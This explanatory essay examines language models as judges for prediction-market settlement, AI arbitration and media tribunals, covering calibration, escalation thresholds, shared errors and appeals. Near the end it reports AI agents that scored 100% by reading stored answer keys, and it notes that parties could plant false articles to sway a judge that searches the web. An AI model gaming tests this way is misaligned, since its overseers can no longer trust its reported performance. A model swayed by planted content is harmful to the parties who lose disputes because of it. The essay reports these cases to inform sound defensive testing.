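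Hall accepts that the model will sometimes misread an article or invent a fact, but argues that people can allow for errors they know about: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Predictability may be enough for a fair bet. But Hall's stated reason for caring how prediction markets settle is that they are a source of information, and predictability is a poor defence of them in that role.

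Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and everyone knows that the judge accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. The chance of a "Yes" verdict is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.117

A contract that pays $1 for "Yes" should therefore trade at about 12 cents. Traders would lose nothing on average at that price, but anyone who read it as the chance of the event would overestimate that chance by a factor of almost six. Hall criticises the present system because its prices partly reflect guesses about how the voters will rule, and a predictable but inaccurate model would have the same effect.

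The chosen judge may also be unavailable when it is needed, because companies withdraw old models and a bet can run for years. If the contract names a successor, traders no longer know which judge they will get. If it lets a committee choose one, that brings back the discretion Hall wanted to remove. Naming a model with public weights avoids these problems, though such a model may be less capable than the best company models. The contract would also have to fix the number of runs.

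Hall also leaves open what to do when the model is obviously wrong, listing this among the matters that people would still have to govern. If people can overrule the model, traders must again guess what those people will do, but if nobody can, the contract pays the wrong side even when everyone can see the mistake. Because a great deal of money may depend on the verdict, the parties and their allies may also produce articles or arguments designed to sway the model.

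Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy that keeps the human voters. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could put up a bond to have a trusted reviewer check it, and voters who had supported a wrong outcome would lose their stake. The system would accept a dispute only if the voters had committed enough money to make cheating unprofitable. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, using the middle of three assumptions about the cost of checking, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were no more than about $120 for 99% of the markets accepted. The proposal is designed to counter manipulation, and its guarantee of correct settlement covers only markets with a well-defined outcome, so the reviewer would still have to decide what counts as a suit.

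### Tribunals outside the betting markets

People have also started to offer AI judgments on disputes unrelated to betting. In spring 2026, the lawyer and businessman Aron D'Souza launched Objection AI, which he called a "private AI tribunal" for claims made in the media. The investor Peter Thiel was among its backers. *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026) reports that the tribunal's cases included whether the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted the "horse dewormer" ivermectin as a cure for Covid-19, and whether Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, is a war criminal, as Senator Bernie Sanders has claimed.

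The disputes about Rogan and Netanyahu are largely about interpretation. Recordings can establish what Rogan said about ivermectin, but whether he "promoted" it, and whether "horse dewormer" is a fair description of a drug that doctors also prescribe to people, depends on how one reads the words. The claim about Netanyahu depends on legal definitions and on evidence about a war. People who bet under published rules have accepted those rules, but a reporter who never agreed to the tribunal has little reason to accept its interpretation. The site went offline in late May. D'Souza told Parmar that the team was rebuilding it because customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay more for them.

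In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person decide it, whereas Objection AI's targets may not have consented. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced an AI system for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it.

In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their arguments and documents, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts a decision, called an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The model therefore does much of the judging, though the decision is formally the arbitrator's. The parties see the summaries but not the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

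Demand seems to have been low at first. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association claims savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. The law firm repeats these figures, so they were in circulation by May, but any figures from before the first award cannot be based on finished cases. The association planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, but its page on the AI Arbitrator lists only construction.

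A person's signature on an arbitration award does not show how much of the judgment was theirs. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI. The article raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect overreliance when an award contains no glaring errors such as invented cases.

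A Polish experiment suggests that such errors could be hard to notice. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and applicants to join it must write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark them too, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

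| Author of the judgment | Committee: total out of 100 | GPT-4o: total out of 100 | Committee: use of the law | GPT-4o: use of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them easily. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct GPT-4o's marks, because they were most inflated for the worst judgment. They were higher than the committee's by 51 points for GPT-4.1, 60 for Claude and 77 for Bielik, a small Polish model. GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 points out of 30 for use of the law, but the committee had found citations to provisions that do not exist, citations to real provisions that did not apply, and a legal problem that was not in the case.

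GPT-4o gave the language of each of the two better judgments 8 points out of 10, and the committee gave it 7. Good prose seems to have hidden the faults in the argument from both of them. The committee members said that the judgments had looked sound until they read more closely.

This test used one old model, GPT-4o, to mark three texts, so it does not show how a current model would do. The committee members also probably knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. But GPT-4o was given the correct analysis. In most of the tests where judges compared short answers with a reference, the reference was enough for them to mark well. Here GPT-4o also had to decide whether a long argument applied the right rules to the case, and it still missed things despite having the reference.

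In the same study, Karp and colleagues also tested models on facts alone, asking them to extract details from 101 cases, such as when someone filed an appeal, what fee they paid and whether they notified the other side. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no details and 98.1% on the rest. But the committee gave it no points when it had to decide which laws applied to facts like these.

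## When a verdict can stand and when a person must decide

GPT-4.1 was right on about 98% of the details it extracted from Polish procurement cases. That is good enough for some decisions and not for others, depending on what a mistake would cost. A simple rule is to escalate a verdict, meaning pass it to a person, when

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that this particular verdict is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of human review.

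Suppose a judge's verdict is that the Kelmouth Bridge opened in 1934, with a 5% chance of being wrong, and a local historian would check the archive for $100. If the museum wants the date for postcards that would cost $400 to reprint, the expected loss is $20, which is less than the historian's fee, so the verdict can stand. If a $50,000 bequest depends on the date, the expected loss is $2,500 and the check is worth paying for. The check breaks even when the chance of error, p, equals the fee divided by the loss from an error, c / L. That is 25% for the postcards and 0.2% for the bequest.

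This version of the rule assumes that the historian is always right. If the historian is wrong with probability h, review is worthwhile only when

(p − h) × L > c

With h at 1%, the break-even for the bequest rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. If the judge is less likely to be wrong than the historian, even free review makes the outcome worse on average.

The parties can usually estimate L and c, but p is much harder to estimate. A judge's average error rate is a poor substitute, because a 2% average can include some verdicts that are almost certainly right and others that are close to guesses.

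### Asking the judge how sure it is

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the judge for its confidence, but Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence greatly overstated how often they were right. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested accepting only the verdicts in which GPT-4 had at least 85% confidence. If that confidence were accurate, these verdicts would have agreed with people at least 85% of the time. On two of the four sets of human preferences, agreement fell below 85% in every run.

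Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether documents supported 2,700 texts and how confident they were in their answers. Hsiao then sorted the answers by confidence, split them into equal groups and calculated the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A second prompt warned the judge that it had been overconfident and told it to argue both sides before deciding. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

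| Judge | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, second prompt | Balanced accuracy, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | 83.0 |

The newer models were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but most had a larger calibration error. Nearly all the improvement came from the warning. The warning was the same for every text, so it could reduce general overconfidence but couldn't help the judge identify which verdicts were wrong.

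A low calibration error also doesn't show that a judge's confidence is useful for choosing which verdicts to escalate to a person. A judge that is right 82% of the time and always states 82% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts.

The probabilities a model assigns to its verdict tokens are an alternative, but they are increasingly hard to get. Hsiao notes that Claude models have never provided them, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that recent OpenAI models provide them only in some configurations. The probabilities can also mislead. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that they rose above 0.999 when the judge replied in a fixed format. For three Qwen3.5 models, a correct verdict had a higher probability than an incorrect one only 32% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

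### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

People who have labelled cases can use them to test a confidence signal before relying on it. Badshah and colleagues did this with the entropy of the judge's verdict. For each possible cut-off, they counted the errors among the verdicts it would accept and calculated an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. They then chose the cut-offs that accepted the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target.

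The average error rate among accepted verdicts met the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But with a strict target, people still had to judge most of the answers. When Qwen3-14B judged answers from Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it could accept 21% of them with a 5% error target and 78% with a 10% target. On HotpotQA, it could accept only 2% and 26% with the same targets. When the answers came from the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the HotpotQA figures fell to 0% and 7%.

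The method assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, so a cut-off chosen on trivia questions offers no guarantee for a dispute over a bequest.

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce a set of possible answers instead of one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) applied it to four judges that scored summaries from 1 to 5. For each judge, they measured the gaps between its scores and people's scores and found the gap size that covered at least 90% of the cases. If that gap is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a 4, the set is {3, 4, 5}. The human score should fall inside such sets at least 90% of the time.

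For factual consistency, the sets contained 4.5 to 5.0 of the five possible scores on average, so they excluded almost none. Gupta and Kumar recommend sending a summary to a person when its set contains all five scores. They treat set size as a sign of how far to trust a score, because larger sets went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.576 across all judges and criteria). They also conclude that set size reflects how hard the document is to judge, because different judges tended to give larger sets to the same documents (an average correlation between judges of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the four criteria).

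Their formula does not support the conclusion about difficulty. A judge's distance is the same for every summary it scores on a given criterion, so the size of the set depends only on the score. With a distance of 1, every 4 gets a set of three scores and every 5 a set of two, however difficult the document. Two judges can therefore agree on the size of a set just because they gave the summary similar scores. The correlation between set size and error was also much weaker within single criteria, at 0.34 for consistency and about zero for relevance. The 90% guarantee holds only on average, and Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it may fail for harder documents.

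If the verdict is only "correct" or "incorrect", the same formula would either accept every verdict or escalate every one, because the distance can only be 0 or 1. Conformal prediction can help with such verdicts only if it also uses something that varies between cases, such as a confidence score.

### Errors that every judge shares

Agreement between repeated runs is another possible signal. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well it reveals mistakes in models' answers to questions. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong and separated the mistakes the model repeated every time from those that varied.

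When a model's mistake varied between samples, a measure of disagreement between those samples ranked it as more suspect than a correct answer 82% to 92% of the time. When the model repeated the same mistake, this fell to 36% to 54%, about the same as guessing. Larger models made fewer varying mistakes, but their repeated mistakes were about as common or slightly more common. The models were small and are now old, but repeated mistakes are hard to detect this way in any model.

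A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. This is less reassuring for judges, because two judges that are both wrong about whether a claim is true must give the same verdict, whereas two models can answer an open question wrongly in different ways.

Kohli found that, even with three labels to choose from, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, so checking for disagreement would not have caught these errors.

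### What Kota's rule leaves for people

On the 1,189 settled bets, Kota accepted a verdict only if all three judges agreed and their average stated confidence was at least about 0.91. This rule covered 563 questions, or 47%. Of those verdicts, 97.87% were right and about 12 were wrong. It left the other 626 questions for people to decide.

The table also shows when a $100 review by someone who is always right would be worthwhile for each group.

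| Judges' verdicts | Questions | Wrong | Share wrong | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 12 | 2.1% | $4,700 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 102 | 24.6% | $410 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 89 | 42.2% | $240 |

If the same rule is used for every question, people will review some verdicts needlessly and miss others that need review. A split verdict could be enough to settle a $50 bet, but a person should decide when $10,000 is at stake, even if the verdict is unanimous and confident.

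The judges' confidence did more to remove errors than their agreement did, although Kota calls agreement the strongest signal. Accepting every unanimous verdict would have let through 114 errors in 978 cases (11.7%), while accepting every high-confidence verdict would have let through 32 in 609 (5.3%). The confidence scores were therefore useful for sorting verdicts, whether or not they were accurate as probabilities.

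The panel was already right on 435 of the 626 questions left for people. If reviewers were right 95% of the time, they would make about 31 mistakes on these questions, compared with 12 among the accepted verdicts, so the accuracy of the whole system would depend mainly on the reviewers.

The 97.87% is also uncertain. Kota set the confidence cut-off at the median of the same data used to test it. Even if the 1,189 questions were independent, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 4%. They came from only 703 markets, so they were not fully independent.

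Neither signal identifies the 12 errors, because the judges were unanimous and confident in all of them. Kota suggests letting judges answer that the evidence is insufficient, since they had to choose "yes" or "no" even when their sources did not cover the event. UMA's experimental AI judge can already return "Too Early". People should also recheck a random sample of accepted verdicts, although a sample of 50 from Kota's 563 would contain only about one error on average.

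In a real dispute, one party could also cause a shared error on purpose by planting a false article in the search results that all the judges use.

### Tests before the first dispute

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone relies on a model as a judge:

1. Report Cohen's κ or a similar measure alongside raw agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
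3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored replies switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.
5. If repeat agreement is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks suit a judge that compares answers. The second and fifth do not apply to a judge that checks single claims, and a benchmark about preferences is little help in evaluating one. Many of the newest models also do not support a temperature of 0. The protocol does not test the judge's confidence, and it sets no minimum κ, so an inaccurate judge could complete every step.

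Before a model judges factual disputes, it should be tested on labelled cases of the same kind, with the evidence and search tools it will use in practice. The number of test cases limits how much money can depend on its verdicts. For the $50,000 bequest and a historian who is wrong 1% of the time, the model's error rate must be below 1.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 250 cases with no mistakes, or nearly 400 with one.

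Someone has to check the labels and make sure the judge cannot look them up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true score was 68%. Wahi's remedy is to plant cases that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. A judge with web search could be tested in a similar way, by planting a false outcome in a file it has no reason to open.

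The results should give false acceptances and false rejections separately, since one may do far more harm than the other. Each case also needs several runs and several wordings of the question. The software should send any reply it cannot parse to a person. One of Wahi's systems silently replaced unreadable ratings with 3 out of 5, which made a judge look more accurate after all its instructions had been removed.

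The parties have to repeat all of this whenever the model changes. They should also run a fixed set of private cases on a schedule, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

### Reasons, appeals and someone to answer for mistakes

Even if a judge passes all these tests, the losing party needs reasons it can check to find out whether its own case was one of the mistakes. A fluent explanation is not enough. Kota cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The explanations made people's decisions no more accurate than seeing only the AI's confidence did.

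A useful reason for a verdict identifies the sentence in the 1934 newspaper that reports the first crossing, so that the historical society can read it. Software can confirm that the quotation is real and that the date falls in the right period. Wahi argues that if either check fails, it should block the verdict, however persuasive the model's argument is.

A losing party with a right of appeal can use those reasons to challenge the verdict, and appeals also help identify errors. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 verdicts, the losing parties challenged 278, and a person who reviewed only those could correct 90% of the mistakes. Kota's rule, by contrast, sent more than half of all questions to people. Appeals can also expose mistakes that several judges share.

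Appeals work only if the losing side knows enough to object and can afford to. A deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, discourages hopeless challenges but shuts out people who can't pay it. The appeal must also go to someone who looks at the evidence afresh, since another run of the same judge would probably repeat its mistake.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes, partly because the cost rule fails when different people bear the two costs. If the Kelmouth museum runs the judge, it pays the historian's $100, but the person who wrongly loses the bequest is out $50,000. The museum therefore saves money by never escalating. If it had to compensate people for wrong verdicts, it would have a reason to apply the rule properly and test the judge well.

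At the exchange Kalshi, staff settle bets using official sources named in advance, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. Kota says this arrangement provides clear accountability, but it requires traders to trust a single company and is hard to extend to thousands of markets at once.

### The people who would decide instead

Defenders of model judges can reply that people often fall short on the same points. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people marking answers agreed with one another at an average κ of 0.801, while the models that passed its human-likeness test scored between 0.781 and 0.816. The token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes sometimes have money on the outcome, and no higher body hears appeals against their vote.

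A language model judge is fairly compared with the person or group that would otherwise decide, including their errors, delays and conflicts of interest, rather than with a perfect judge. Agreement between markers is only indirect evidence of how the two compare, because people can agree on a wrong answer and marking answers is easier than settling most disputes.

Whether the losing side gets reasons, an appeal and someone to hold accountable also depends more on the institution than on whether a person or a model gives the first verdict. The losing side may fare better under a model whose operator publishes the evidence, pays compensation for mistakes and offers an appeal to an independent person than under an anonymous vote.

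But replacing many people with one model risks repeating the same mistake across many disputes. If the model misreads a newspaper's description of a plan as a report that the plan was carried out, it may make that mistake in every dispute that depends on such a description. A thousand historians who each decide one dispute will make different mistakes, and some will notice that the newspaper described only a plan.
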